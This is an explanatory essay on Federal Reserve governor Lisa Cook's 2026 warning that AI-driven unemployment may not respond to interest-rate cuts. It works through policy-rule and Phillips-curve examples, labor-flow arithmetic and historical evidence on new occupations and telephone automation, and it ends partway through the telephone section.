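# Lisa Cook's warning that AI may raise unemployment that interest-rate cuts cannot offset

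## What Cook said, and the economics needed to follow it

On February 24, 2026, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened a panel on AI and productivity at the National Association for Business Economics conference in Washington. In her speech, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), she said that AI could raise unemployment while the economy keeps growing strongly. Her main point for monetary policy was that, if this happened, the Federal Reserve's usual remedy of cutting interest rates might not bring unemployment down without also adding to inflation. Cook did not forecast how many jobs AI would eliminate, or when.

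Cook sits on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that sets the policy interest rate. Before becoming a governor, she studied the economics of innovation for two decades and used machine learning in her research. President Trump has tried since August 2025 to fire her over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. She remains in office as of mid-November 2026 because the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in June that Trump cannot remove her while she contests the allegation, as Mueller reported in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (2026). The ruling allows him to try again after giving her notice and a chance to respond. A White House committee is now considering whether there is cause to dismiss her, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Its hearing is due on December 14, and she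 has declined to attend under the current terms.

### The speech in outline

Cook began with the long run, which she is optimistic about. AI speeds up the creation of ideas, and the economist Paul Romer's growth theory treats ideas as special because any number of people can share one without using it up. She expected AI to create occupations that nobody can picture yet, and pointed out that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940.

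Her caution concerned the transition. She described AI as an example of what Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which new products and methods replace old ones, along with the firms and jobs that depended on them. Job displacement, the loss of jobs because a technology now does the work, may come before new jobs appear. In the meantime, the unemployment rate may rise and the participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, may fall. She saw early signs of this in weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates, but thought it was too soon to see an effect in the labor market as a whole.

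She then raised two issues for monetary policy, one of which was unemployment. In a productivity boom, she said, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Slack means idle workers and equipment that more spending could put to use without raising inflation. Policymakers would then have to choose between more unemployment and more inflation. She still saw "a role for monetary policy", but thought that education, workforce and other nonmonetary policies might be better targeted at the problem.

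The other issue was the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy at full employment. Cook said that heavy investment in data centers and chips may have raised it for now, and that productivity gains or wider inequality could later lower it. She closed by telling her audience of business economists that employers and policymakers would need their observations to understand the changes as they happen.

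### How a rate cut reaches hiring

Congress has given the Federal Reserve two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, together known as the dual mandate. For stable prices, the Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent yearly inflation, measured by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. Maximum employment has no fixed number, which is one reason officials can look at the same labor market and disagree.

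The FOMC's main tool is a target range for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When the FOMC lowers that range, banks can borrow more cheaply, and the rates on mortgages, car loans and business credit tend to fall too. Households borrow more to buy houses and cars, and firms borrow more to build and buy equipment. Firms that get more orders than their staff can fill hire more people, who spend their wages and so create orders for other firms. This takes months, sometimes more than a year. Cook called it "demand-side monetary policy", meaning changes in interest rates that raise or lower total spending. These changes affect employment only through spending, and the FOMC cannot control which occupations or skills the extra spending will require.

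Raising interest rates has the opposite effect, reducing demand for workers. In a speech at Ohio State University, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America’s Workers?* (2024), Cook described how high rates had cooled an overheated labor market. In mid-2022, inflation peaked at 7 percent and there were two job openings for every unemployed person. Restrictive policy then helped bring demand back into line with supply. By the summer of 2024, inflation had fallen to 2.5 percent and unemployment was 4.2 percent, up from 3.4 percent in early 2023. Rapid growth in the number of people looking for work also helped cool the labor market.

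A rate cut produces jobs when the economy has slack, meaning idle workers and machines, because firms can meet new orders at roughly the old prices. Without slack, a cut mostly raises prices, because firms compete for the same workers, pay them more, and pass the cost on to customers. The dividing line is the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate when the economy has no slack and demand is not pushing inflation up or down. It is above zero even in good times, since people need time to move between jobs and some cannot do the jobs on offer.

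Suppose the natural rate is 4 percent and actual unemployment is 6 percent. The 2-point difference is cyclical unemployment, which comes from too little spending and which lower interest rates can reduce. Structural unemployment persists even when spending is sufficient, because workers' skills, locations or occupations do not match the available jobs. If structural unemployment rises by 2 points, the natural rate rises with it, and an economy with 6 percent unemployment may have no slack. The headline figure is the same in both cases, and nobody can observe the natural rate directly, so economists have to infer it from wages, prices and vacancies, often well after the fact.

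The neutral rate, or r*, plays a similar part for interest rates, and economists usually state it after subtracting inflation. If the policy rate is 3.6 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the policy rate after inflation is 0.6 percent. That policy adds to spending if the neutral rate is 1 percent but holds spending back if the neutral rate is zero. Economists must estimate the neutral rate too. In February, Cook defined it as a long-run concept and then discussed where it might be in the short run, as many of her colleagues do.

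### The economy in February 2026

When Cook spoke, the policy rate stood at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. The FOMC had cut it to between 3.75 and 4 percent in October 2025, according to AllMind's *Speech by Governor Cook on the economic outlook and monetary policy*, and by another quarter point in December, the last of three cuts in a row. In January the FOMC voted 10–2 to leave the rate unchanged, with Cook in the majority, as Saphir reported in *Fed’s Cook says it’s time to ‘wait and see’ on rates* (2026).

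Cook had explained that vote in *Economic Outlook* (2026), a speech in Miami three weeks before the Washington panel. PCE inflation was an estimated 2.9 percent over the year to December, and 3 percent without food and energy. Progress on inflation had "essentially stalled" in 2025, largely because tariffs had raised goods prices. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in December and 4.3 percent in the figures she cited in Washington, against an average of 6.2 percent over the 50 years before the pandemic. Payrolls grew by only 50,000 a month in November and December, but Cook attributed much of that weakness to immigration policy and demographics, which had reduced the supply of workers about as fast as demand for them had eased. She judged the labor market to be roughly in balance and saw inflation as the greater risk.

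When inflation is at 2 percent or below, a central bank that is unsure whether a rise in unemployment is cyclical or due to AI can cut rates and see what happens. Inflation is now almost a point above target, for reasons that have little to do with AI, so a mistaken cut would do more harm.

### How the press reported it

Some coverage was more definite than Cook's speech. Reuters opened *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* by stating that AI "has triggered a generational shift" in the American labor market. Cook said, "We appear to be approaching the most significant reorganization of work in generations." The gap is smaller than these quotations suggest, because she also said that evidence had emerged "that the transition has commenced." She did not claim that it had reached the overall figures. The financial news site investingLive kept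 her qualification, writing that AI "could trigger" the reorganization.

The word "structural" does not appear in the published speech. Reuters used it to explain Cook's reasoning, and PYMNTS's *Fed's Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit* put quotation marks around a sentence ending in "essentially structural change", which looks like a paraphrase of a sentence in the published text. The term is reasonable as economics, since unemployment that rises without an increase in slack is not cyclical. But Cook spoke of "churn" and of a transition, and churn can also mean that people are between jobs for a while and then find work. She did not say how long the unemployment she had in mind would last.

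The phrase "broader policy toolkit" also comes from a headline in PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments. It refers to her single sentence on education, workforce and other nonmonetary policy. She did not propose a new instrument for the Federal Reserve or a particular program for Congress.

In the discussion after her prepared remarks, Cook said that AI's impact may take five to 10 years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics, Bloomberg's Curran reported in *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss*. She added that the Federal Reserve already accounts for AI in its forecasts, through data-center investment and the possible effects on the neutral rate. The delay in the statistics complicates her argument, which starts from a productivity boom. If jobs disappear years before the statistics show the boom, the FOMC would have to decide that the economy was in one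 before the data could confirm it. Curran also noted that a report on AI's economic risks from Citrini Research, a little-known firm, had thrown the stock market into turmoil the day before.

### From Toronto in 2023 to Miami in 2026

Cook had been giving speeches about AI for more than two years by then. In September 2023 she addressed a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in Toronto, and Axios' *Top Fed official sees "cautious optimism" in economic impact of AI* reported that this was the first time a top Federal Reserve official had spoken in detail about AI's effects on the whole economy. In that speech, *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior* (2023), she recalled that the motor vehicle had put stable hands out of work and created jobs for mechanics. She warned that a few workers might bear large losses while many gained a little, and said that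 the Federal Reserve has no role in setting policies that help workers directly.

A year later, at Ohio State, she offered three questions for judging how AI would affect a given job. How many of its tasks can AI perform well enough? Does AI replace the worker in those tasks, or make the worker more useful? And how much more of the product will customers buy when it gets cheaper? Her example for the third question was software. If AI halves the programming hours in a project, programmers as a group have more work if customers order three times as many projects, but less if they order only 50% more. In 2024 Cook didn't say which would happen, but seventeen months later, in Washington, she gave coders as her leading example of an occupation in which demand for labor had declined.

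In an October 2024 speech in Atlanta, *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity* (2024), Cook said AI was likely to become a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy, keeps improving and sets off further inventions. But she already expected the benefits to arrive with "long and variable lags", because firms have to reorganize before a new tool makes them more productive. In Toronto she had given the standard example of the electric dynamo, which American firms began using in the 1890s but which did not raise manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

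Cook first raised the natural rate in July 2025, when she said in *AI* (2025), another speech to the National Bureau of Economic Research, that AI might change "our estimate of the natural rate of unemployment". She said a successful response to the disruption of jobs would be "of paramount importance" but "lies outside the mandate of monetary policy." In February 2026 she went beyond the question of responsibility and warned that even if a central bank wanted to reduce unemployment caused by AI, lower rates might mostly raise inflation.

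Most parts of Cook's warning appear in her Miami speech. She said that AI might destroy jobs before it creates new ones, and that the costs of AI investment might arrive before the productivity gains that would hold inflation down. She also discussed slack and demand-side policy, but in relation to the gloomy mood of American households, which she did not see as a sign of slack that lower rates could cure. In Washington she applied the same reasoning to unemployment.

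Cook later said in *JULY 15, 2026 ECONOMIC OUTLOOK* (2026) that the most dire predictions about AI and jobs had not come true so far. She still saw "a significant risk" to jobs from AI, though no greater than a year earlier. Inflation was then an estimated 3.7 percent and unemployment was 4.2 percent.

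## Cook's argument that rate cuts may not offset AI unemployment

Cook made the argument in four sentences of her Washington speech. Step by step, it runs:

1. AI continues to raise labor productivity, which is output per hour worked.
2. Output keeps growing strongly while some workers lose their jobs and look for others.
3. The unemployment rate rises.
4. That rise may not mean that slack has increased.
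5. Lower interest rates may then raise inflation as well as employment.
6. Policymakers would face a tradeoff between their two goals.

She stated all of these steps, but hedged most of them with "if", "may" or "could". She was firmest about productivity, referring to "a productivity boom such as this" as if one had begun. She did not say that AI was certain to raise unemployment.

In her Washington speech, Cook left out a step in her argument, which is that the natural rate of unemployment has risen about as much as unemployment itself. She had raised that possibility in July 2025, and Reuters added the step when it explained the speech. If the natural rate rose by less than unemployment, part of the increase in unemployment would be slack, which a rate cut could reduce.

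Cook also assumed that people who lose work to AI cannot easily take the jobs that extra spending creates. Suppose the FOMC cuts rates and households order more new houses. Builders need electricians and roofers, but the unemployed are mostly programmers and customer-service staff. A few retrain quickly, but to fill the remaining jobs, builders bid for electricians who already have work, which raises wages and then house prices. The electricians spend more, and some of that money reaches software firms, but those firms may use AI to meet the new demand instead of hiring. The cut has created jobs, though few for the people AI displaced, and it has raised prices. If programmers could become electricians in a month, they would hold wages down, and the same cut would reduce unemployment much more.

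If AI raises the natural rate of unemployment, the rest of Cook's reasoning is orthodox. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, attributes the long-run unemployment rate largely to nonmonetary factors. Whether AI would raise that rate is uncertain, and the evidence from past experience is mixed. Hall and Kudlyak (2023), in *The Active Role of the Natural Rate of Unemployment during Cyclical Recoveries*, found that the natural rate closely followed actual unemployment during the recovery from 2009 to 2020, contrary to the usual view that it barely moves. If they are right, the natural rate can change by several percentage points within a decade, as Cook's argument may require. But it fell over that period, so a high natural rate need not last.

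The productivity boom of the late 1990s fits her argument less well. Lenzu (2026) recounts in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* that unemployment then fell well below economists' estimates of the natural rate without sustained inflation. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had resisted calls to raise rates aggressively because he thought the standard estimates of what the economy could produce were out of date. For Cook to be right, AI would have to displace workers, or leave them in the wrong occupations, on a larger scale than computers did in the 1990s.

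### How output can grow while employment falls

Job losses usually come with recessions, but employment can also fall, and unemployment rise, while the economy grows strongly. Employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in output per worker. If output grows 3 percent in a year and output per worker grows 3.5 percent, employment falls by about 0.5 percent, or nearly 800,000 jobs in an economy with 160 million. If output per worker grew only 2 percent, the same economy would add about 1.6 million jobs.

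Productivity growth of 3.5 percent would be fast. According to the Chicago Fed, US labor productivity growth averaged 2.5 percent in 2023–26, up from 1.1 percent in 2011–19. Those figures measure output per hour. If firms that need fewer hours shorten the working week instead of cutting staff, output per worker rises more slowly than output per hour, and fewer people lose their jobs.

The rise in unemployment also depends on how many people want work. If employment falls by 0.5 percent a year and the labor force stays the same size, the unemployment rate takes a little over four years to go from 4.3 to 6.3 percent. That rise takes a little over two years if the labor force grows by 0.5 percent a year, and doesn't happen if the labor force shrinks at that rate. A shrinking labor force is realistic, since Cook had linked slow payroll growth in late 2025 to immigration policy and demographics.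 People who stop looking for work are also not counted as unemployed, so AI could do considerable damage that appears only in the participation rate.

Many economists doubt that AI would change unemployment much. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026 about several scenarios of AI progress by 2030. The median unemployment forecasts differed little between scenarios, as Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* reported, and the economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a probability of only 14 percent. They answered before most of the AI progress of 2026, so that probability may now be too low. Their view that even rapid progress would leave unemployment about the same challenges Cook's argument more than the low probability does, because the policy problem she describes starts with a rise in unemployment.

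The arithmetic also doesn't explain why output grew by 3 percent instead of 3.5. Customers may not have spent enough to buy everything the economy could now produce. If so, the productivity gain itself created slack, as critics of Cook's conclusion argue.

### Two economies with 6.3 percent unemployment

How much the natural rate matters is easiest to see with numbers. The Federal Reserve publishes several formulas, known as policy rules, that turn inflation and unemployment into a suggested interest rate. Officials consult them but do not follow any of them strictly. One of them, the "balanced-approach" rule, is:

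policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (natural rate − unemployment)

The first two terms add inflation to the neutral rate. The rule then adds half a point for each point of inflation above 2 percent and subtracts 2 points for each point of unemployment above the natural rate.

The following example is not a forecast. In it, the neutral rate is 1 percent and inflation is 3 percent. The rule uses PCE inflation excluding food and energy, which was about 3 percent when Cook spoke. Unemployment starts at 4.3 percent, as in January 2026. The natural rate of unemployment is also 4.3 percent, close to the 4.2 percent that Business Recorder reported as the median estimate of Federal Reserve officials. The rule then gives an interest rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0, or 4.5 percent.

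Now unemployment rises to 6.3 percent. In case A, the natural rate stays at 4.3 percent, so all 2 points of the increase are slack. The rule subtracts 4 points and gives an interest rate of 0.5 percent. In case B, AI has raised the natural rate to 5.8 percent, leaving half a point of slack. The rule subtracts 1 point and gives an interest rate of 3.5 percent. The FOMC's target range was 3.5 to 3.75 percent when Cook spoke, so the rule would imply a cut of about 3 points in case A and almost no cut in case B.

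| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Natural rate of unemployment | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Slack (the difference) | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Balanced-approach rule | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Taylor (1993) rule | 2.5% | 4% |
| First-difference rule, 2026 version | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The 3-point difference comes partly from the choice of rule. The older Taylor rule, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, subtracts 1 point instead of 2 for each point of slack, so the rates it prescribes for the two cases differ by only 1.5 points. The first-difference rule starts from last quarter's interest rate and responds to the change in unemployment over the past year, so it doesn't require an estimate of the natural rate. If the whole rise in unemployment happens within a year and the policy rate starts in the middle of its February range, this rule gives 2.1 percent in both cases.

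That ignores the problem without solving it. In case B, the rate of 2.1 percent is well below what either of the other rules gives, and in case A the balanced-approach rule would require the FOMC to cut much further. The Federal Reserve cites research suggesting that rules of this kind often make employment and inflation more volatile. The first-difference formula in the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2025) still included the natural rate and would give 3.6 percent in case B.

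An official who sees only the 6.3 percent can make one of two mistakes. If the economy is in case B and the FOMC sets rates for case A, the policy rate will be 3 points too low and inflation will rise. Cook warned about this mistake in her speech. The opposite mistake would be just as large. If the economy is in case A and the FOMC sets rates for case B, it will leave in place 2 points of unemployment that it could have reduced, or 3.4 million people in a labor force of 170 million.

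### What it would cost to hold unemployment down

Cook did not say that rate cuts would have no effect on unemployment caused by AI. Even in case B, a large enough cut could bring unemployment back to 4.3 percent, at least for a time. What that would do to inflation depends on the Phillips curve, the relationship by which inflation tends to rise as unemployment falls. A simple version is:

inflation = expected inflation + 0.3 × (natural rate − unemployment)

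The slope of the curve, 0.3, is also assumed for this example. If people expect inflation of 3 percent, then in case B, holding unemployment at 4.3 percent keeps it 1.5 points below the natural rate. This adds 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45 points, to inflation, bringing it to 3.45 percent.

In case A, cutting rates to return unemployment to 4.3 percent leaves inflation at the 3 percent that people expect. If unemployment stayed at 6.3 percent, the slack would pull inflation down to 2.4 percent. The cut therefore makes inflation 0.6 points higher than it would otherwise be, as it would in case B, but in case A this only brings inflation back to where it started.

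Keeping 2.5 million people in work would add 0.45 points to inflation at first, but whether the increase stays at 0.45 depends on expectations. If households and firms go on expecting 3 percent, inflation settles at 3.45 percent. If they come to expect whatever inflation was last year, each year adds another 0.45 points, taking inflation to 3.9 percent in the second year and 5.25 percent after five years. To get it back to 3 percent with the same curve, the FOMC would have to hold unemployment 1.5 points above the natural rate, at 7.3 percent, for another five years, which would cancel out all the employment gained earlier.

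Milton Friedman described the mechanism in a 1968 paper, which Cochrane (2018) quotes at length in *Friedman 1968 at 50*. When a central bank pushes unemployment below the natural rate, employers compete for scarce workers. Wages catch up with prices, labor is no longer cheap to hire, and unemployment starts to rise again. To prevent that, the central bank has to stimulate the economy again, so it can hold unemployment down only if inflation keeps accelerating.

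The calculation changes if the natural rate is high only temporarily. Suppose displaced workers move into new occupations after two years and the natural rate returns to 4.3 percent. If the FOMC had held unemployment at 4.3 percent throughout, inflation would have risen by a total of 0.9 points, even if people expected each year's inflation to match the previous year's. The FOMC would then have to bring inflation back down. Some officials might accept that to spare people two years without work. Cook did not say how much extra inflation she would accept to reduce AI unemployment.

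Inflation expectations were fairly steady when she gave the speech. In Miami, Cook had said that measures of longer-run expectations were stable and short-run ones had fallen since the previous spring. But she was "watching the clock", because inflation was more likely to become entrenched the longer it stayed above target. In May she warned that, after five years of above-target inflation, even temporary shocks could have more lasting effects on how firms set prices and wages, according to investingLive's *Fed Gov Cook says rates should hold for now* (2026). Each further year of above-target inflation makes the accelerating version of the example more plausible.

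The slope is also uncertain. Holding unemployment at 4.3 percent in case B would add only 0.15 points to inflation in the first year with a slope of 0.1, but 0.9 points with a slope of 0.6. In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Furlanetto and Lepetit (2024) review the difficulties of estimating the slope, the evidence that the curve may have flattened before the pandemic, and the role of nonlinearities in inflation afterwards. A nonlinear curve can be steeper when workers are scarce, so an estimate from years when they were plentiful could understate the inflation in case B. Hall and Kudlyak also argue that economists who treat the natural rate as nearly constant when it is moving will find a slope that is too low.

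AI might change the slope of the Phillips curve, and Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thinks it could become steeper or flatter. Pricing software lets firms change prices more often, which makes inflation respond faster to demand. But if AI leads firms to watch their competitors' prices more closely, they may pass on less of their own cost increases. AI could also help firms fill extra orders from existing capacity, or it could leave them competing for scarce chips and specialists.

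Higher output per hour of work can hold down inflation, but Lenzu argues that in the short run this happens only if efficiency improves by more than the costs of labor, chips and other inputs rise. Reorganizing a business around a new technology can lower its productivity at first. Meanwhile, firms and households that expect to be richer may start spending before the gains arrive. This supports Cook's caution about inflation but fits poorly with her premise that the productivity boom has already started. If productivity has yet to rise much, AI is less able to raise unemployment in the way she described.

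### From gloomy households to unemployed workers

In Miami, Cook had applied this reasoning to consumer sentiment, which was lower than she would have expected in a solid economy. Weak sentiment usually goes with a downturn, and a central bank might take it as a reason to cut rates.

Cook gave four reasons for reading it differently. Households were comparing the economy with the very strong one of a year or two before. AI had made people unsure whether there would be jobs for them and their families. The costs of housing, education, health care and childcare had risen faster than wages for decades. And people had lived through five years of high inflation, which drew attention to those other costs. She called these reasons "real" and "deeply concerning" but did not think they revealed slack that "our typical demand-side monetary policy" could tackle. For the part of the gloom caused by inflation,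 she thought the best thing the Federal Reserve could do was return inflation to target, which if anything was a reason not to cut rates.

Explaining away a rise in unemployment is more serious than discounting a poor sentiment survey, which may lead an official to misread the economy for a few months. Sentiment is only an indicator, but maximum employment is one of the Federal Reserve's two goals, and an official who wrongly discounts 2 percentage points of unemployment is failing to meet it.

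Some evidence in Cook's Miami speech also pointed to ordinary weak demand. The share of employed people working part time because they could not find full-time work, or because business was slow, had jumped at the end of 2025. Unemployment had risen since the spring among young people and Black workers, whose unemployment, Cook noted, tends to follow the business cycle more closely than the overall rate does. She later linked unemployment among recent graduates to AI, but because most of them are young, weak demand could explain at least some of it. She did not try to separate the two causes, which was unnecessary while overall unemployment was 4.3 percent.

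### What Cook would still use interest rates for

Cook did not argue that the Federal Reserve should ignore AI unemployment. In Miami, she said that the three rate cuts of late 2025 would continue to support the labor market. According to investingLive, she said at Stanford in May that she would cut rates if the labor market deteriorated and was prepared to raise them if inflation did not come down in good time. She did not say how she would tell whether AI had caused a deterioration, or whether that would change her response.

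When its employment and inflation goals conflict, the FOMC weighs how far each is from where it should be and how long each may take to return, according to the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026). The statement calls this "a balanced approach", a general principle distinct from the formula of the same name. The FOMC must still estimate the natural rate of unemployment to apply it. In case B, with unemployment at 6.3 percent, employment is only half a point short of its maximum, and the other 1.5 points of the increase in unemployment do not count as a departure from the goal.

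On a strict reading, this makes Cook's tradeoff smaller than it sounds. If maximum employment now means 5.8 percent unemployment, the FOMC has no mandate to push unemployment lower, even if that rate is unpopular. But Cook spoke of tradeoffs and of a continuing role for monetary policy, so she does not seem to have been proposing that the FOMC simply accept those workers' unemployment. The statement also says that employment can exceed the FOMC's current estimate of the maximum without necessarily endangering price stability. Officials who suspected that the estimate was wrong could therefore wait to see whether inflation rose before raising rates.

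By the autumn, Cook was focused more on inflation. In September she joined a unanimous vote to raise the policy rate by a quarter point. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* that PCE inflation had been 3.4 percent in August. In a speech on September 28, Cook said there was limited evidence that AI was causing widespread disruption in the labor market, Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*. She expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within a few years, but not soon enough to offset the pressure building in 2026.

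In the same speech, Cook made an argument similar to her February one. Some of the rise in the prices of chips, computers and software reflected a shift of spending toward AI, and she thought it could be a mistake to fight such increases with interest rates. "Our tools are too blunt to target narrow sectors," she said. The Fed cannot use interest rates to lower only chip prices or to help only unemployed programmers. She was more worried about data centers drawing construction workers and energy away from the rest of the economy, because that raises costs for everyone.

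AI could also cause unemployment that rate cuts would help reduce. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, described one such case in November. After years of heavy investment, expected returns on AI could fall, share prices could drop with them, and the economy could slow. Firms would then lay people off because spending had dropped. This unemployment would be cyclical even though AI had triggered it, and the FOMC could respond with ordinary rate cuts if inflation allowed. Cook's warning, by contrast, is about unemployment that rises while productivity and output are still growing. If a crash came when AI was also displacing workers, the FOMC would face both kinds of unemployment at once and would have to decide how far to cut rates before it knew how much of each there was.

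## Why jobs may be lost before new ones appear

Cook's warning depends on timing. In Miami on February 4, she said that "job destruction may precede job creation", and she called the possible delay between the costs of AI investment and its benefits "a dynamic inconsistency problem". If AI created jobs as fast as it eliminated them, and displaced workers could do the new ones, unemployment would not rise and the FOMC would face no tradeoff.

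Cook used "dynamic inconsistency" to describe a lag, but economists normally use the term when a policymaker announces a plan that is best today and later has a reason to abandon it. For example, a central bank might promise low inflation and then be tempted to stimulate the economy once firms and unions have set wages based on that promise.

In Washington on February 24, she repeated the point about timing without using the term, and added that labor force participation might also fall. At Stanford on May 27, Cook (2026), in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, said more plainly that "the timing of costs and benefits of AI may differ". Job losses could still come before job gains, but she had no conclusive evidence that this was happening. Her language had also softened a little, from saying in February that the economy "appeared" to be approaching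 the largest reorganization of work in generations to saying in May that it "could be".

### Why hiring can stop before new work begins

An insurance company with 200 claims clerks could stop hiring more as soon as its managers decided that software could handle routine claims. If 2 percent of the clerks then quit each month and the company replaced none of them, it would have about 157 after a year without dismissing anyone.

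Creating new jobs takes more steps. Cheaper claims handling may allow the insurer to sell policies to people who previously could not afford them, but it has to design the policies and find the customers before it needs more sales staff. If it lowers premiums, customers spend the savings elsewhere, and some other firm has to notice the extra demand, find premises and advertise for workers. A new kind of business also needs a founder and finance. A former clerk then has to hear about the job, learn to do it and perhaps move to another city. Most of these steps have to happen in order, so a delay in one holds up the rest.

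Economists often analyze these changes with a model in which production consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use it to separate three effects on the demand for labor. When machines take over tasks from people, demand for labor falls (the displacement effect). Automation also lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines do not do (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines also raise demand for labor (the reinstatement effect).

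Suppose an industry produces $100 million of output and pays $60 million of it in wages. Automation cuts labor's share of output from 60 to 54 percent, and lower costs raise output by 5 percent. The industry now pays 54 percent of $105 million, or $56.7 million, in wages. If wages per worker stay the same, employment falls by 5.5 percent. Employment would return to its original level if output grew by 11 percent instead of 5, or if new tasks raised labor's share to about 57 percent.

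The arithmetic compares employment before and after automation but doesn't specify how long the change takes. Displacement can start as soon as the software works. The productivity and reinstatement effects take longer, because prices must fall, firms must expand and people must invent new kinds of work. The recovery isn't automatic either. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

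### How a delay raises the unemployment rate

Each month some people lose or leave their jobs and some unemployed people find one. If *s* is the share of employed people who leave work in a month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find it, unemployment settles at the level where the two flows are equal:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

With illustrative rates of 1.12 percent for *s* and 25 percent for *f*, unemployment is 4.3 percent, as it was when Cook spoke. In a labor force of 170 million, about 1.8 million people would move from employment to unemployment each month, and about as many would move back. The table shows how three kinds of year-long disruption would affect that economy.

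| Disruption lasting 12 months | Unemployment at the start | After 12 months | A year after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra job losses of 0.2% of employment a month; everyone finds work at the usual rate | 4.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| No extra job losses; the average search takes six months instead of four | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| The same extra job losses; those displaced find work at only 5% a month | 4.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% |

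The extra losses in the first row come to about 3.9 million jobs over the year. Unemployment rises by only 0.7 percentage points and soon falls back, because a quarter of the unemployed find work every month.

Slower hiring raises unemployment more, even with no extra layoffs. In the second row, *f* falls from 25 to about 17 percent and unemployment rises by 1.8 points. New graduates, one of Cook's examples, would be among the first to suffer because they have no job to keep. In both Miami and Stanford, she cited low layoffs as a sign of a stable labor market, but layoffs would also stay low if firms cut staff by not replacing people who left. She did say in May that firms were hiring little, and suggested uncertainty as one possible reason. Hiring also slows in an ordinary downturn, so a fall in *f* alone is not evidence that AI is the cause.

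The third row is closest to the case that worries Cook. The displaced workers' skills do not match the vacancies, so they take 20 months on average to find a job, and unemployment is still almost a percentage point higher a year after the extra job losses have stopped. If half of those still out of work after the first 12 months gave up looking, the unemployment rate would then be 5.2 percent instead of 6.0, with no more people in work. The rate would leave out nearly half of the increase in joblessness.

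### Where the 60 percent comes from

Cook said that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. Her source, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), estimates that roughly 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. This is a share of jobs rather than occupations, and the two shares can differ because one new title may cover a thousand people and another a million.

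The bureau asks people to write down what they do, and its coders match the answers to an index of around 30,000 titles. When several answers match no title, managers decide whether the work is distinct and common enough to get its own. Autor and colleagues compared the editions of the index decade by decade and excluded titles that only reworded existing ones. They did not count "software applications developer", for instance, because the index already had "software developer".

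The index does not show how many people hold each title, so they had to estimate that too. If 30 of the 100 titles within an occupation were new, they assigned 30 percent of its workers to new work. They checked this method against the 1940 census, for which people's original answers survive. The number of workers in new titles did rise with the share of titles that were new, but less than one for one, and they describe the estimates as approximate. The estimated share of workers in new work ranges from 46 percent in production jobs to 74 percent among professionals.

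Some of the titles are newer than the work they describe. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010, although people had been doing both jobs for decades, but too few for the bureau to list the jobs separately. Much new work is also a specialty within an older trade, such as installing solar panels as an electrician.

This evidence does not show how long displaced workers waited for a new job. The index appears once a decade, so a title added in 2000 could describe work that became common in 1991 or in 1999. The bureau rarely removes old titles, so the index does not show when the work they describe disappeared. It also does not follow individuals, and the people in the new jobs may be the children of those who lost the old ones. The estimate could still be 60 percent even if every displaced worker since 1940 had spent five years unemployed.

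*New Frontiers* also finds that much of the new work between 1940 and 1980 was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, so a displaced office worker has often had to choose between long training and a pay cut. New job titles tended to appear where inventions improved what an occupation could offer its customers. Inventions that automated an occupation's tasks reduced employment and did not lead to new titles there. Whether AI creates work in a field it disrupts may therefore depend on whether it improves what workers there can offer or automates their tasks.

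New work also appeared more slowly in occupations that lost demand to Chinese imports. If a general shortage of spending has the same effect, a weak economy would lengthen the gap between job losses and job gains. That would weaken Cook's argument, in which the length of the transition does not depend on interest rates.

### What happened to the telephone operators

In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Every call went through an operator, who connected it by plugging a wire into a board. Over the next two decades AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States, replaced operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches in more than half of the national network. It usually converted a small city all at once, in a "cutover". Similar cities often switched years apart: Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles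 away, in 1939.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) measured how mechanical telephone switching affected employment by comparing 261 cities that switched to it before the 1940 census with about 2,600 that did not. Most telephone operators were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. After a city switched, the number of operators in this group fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent, which eliminated almost 2 percent of the group's jobs.

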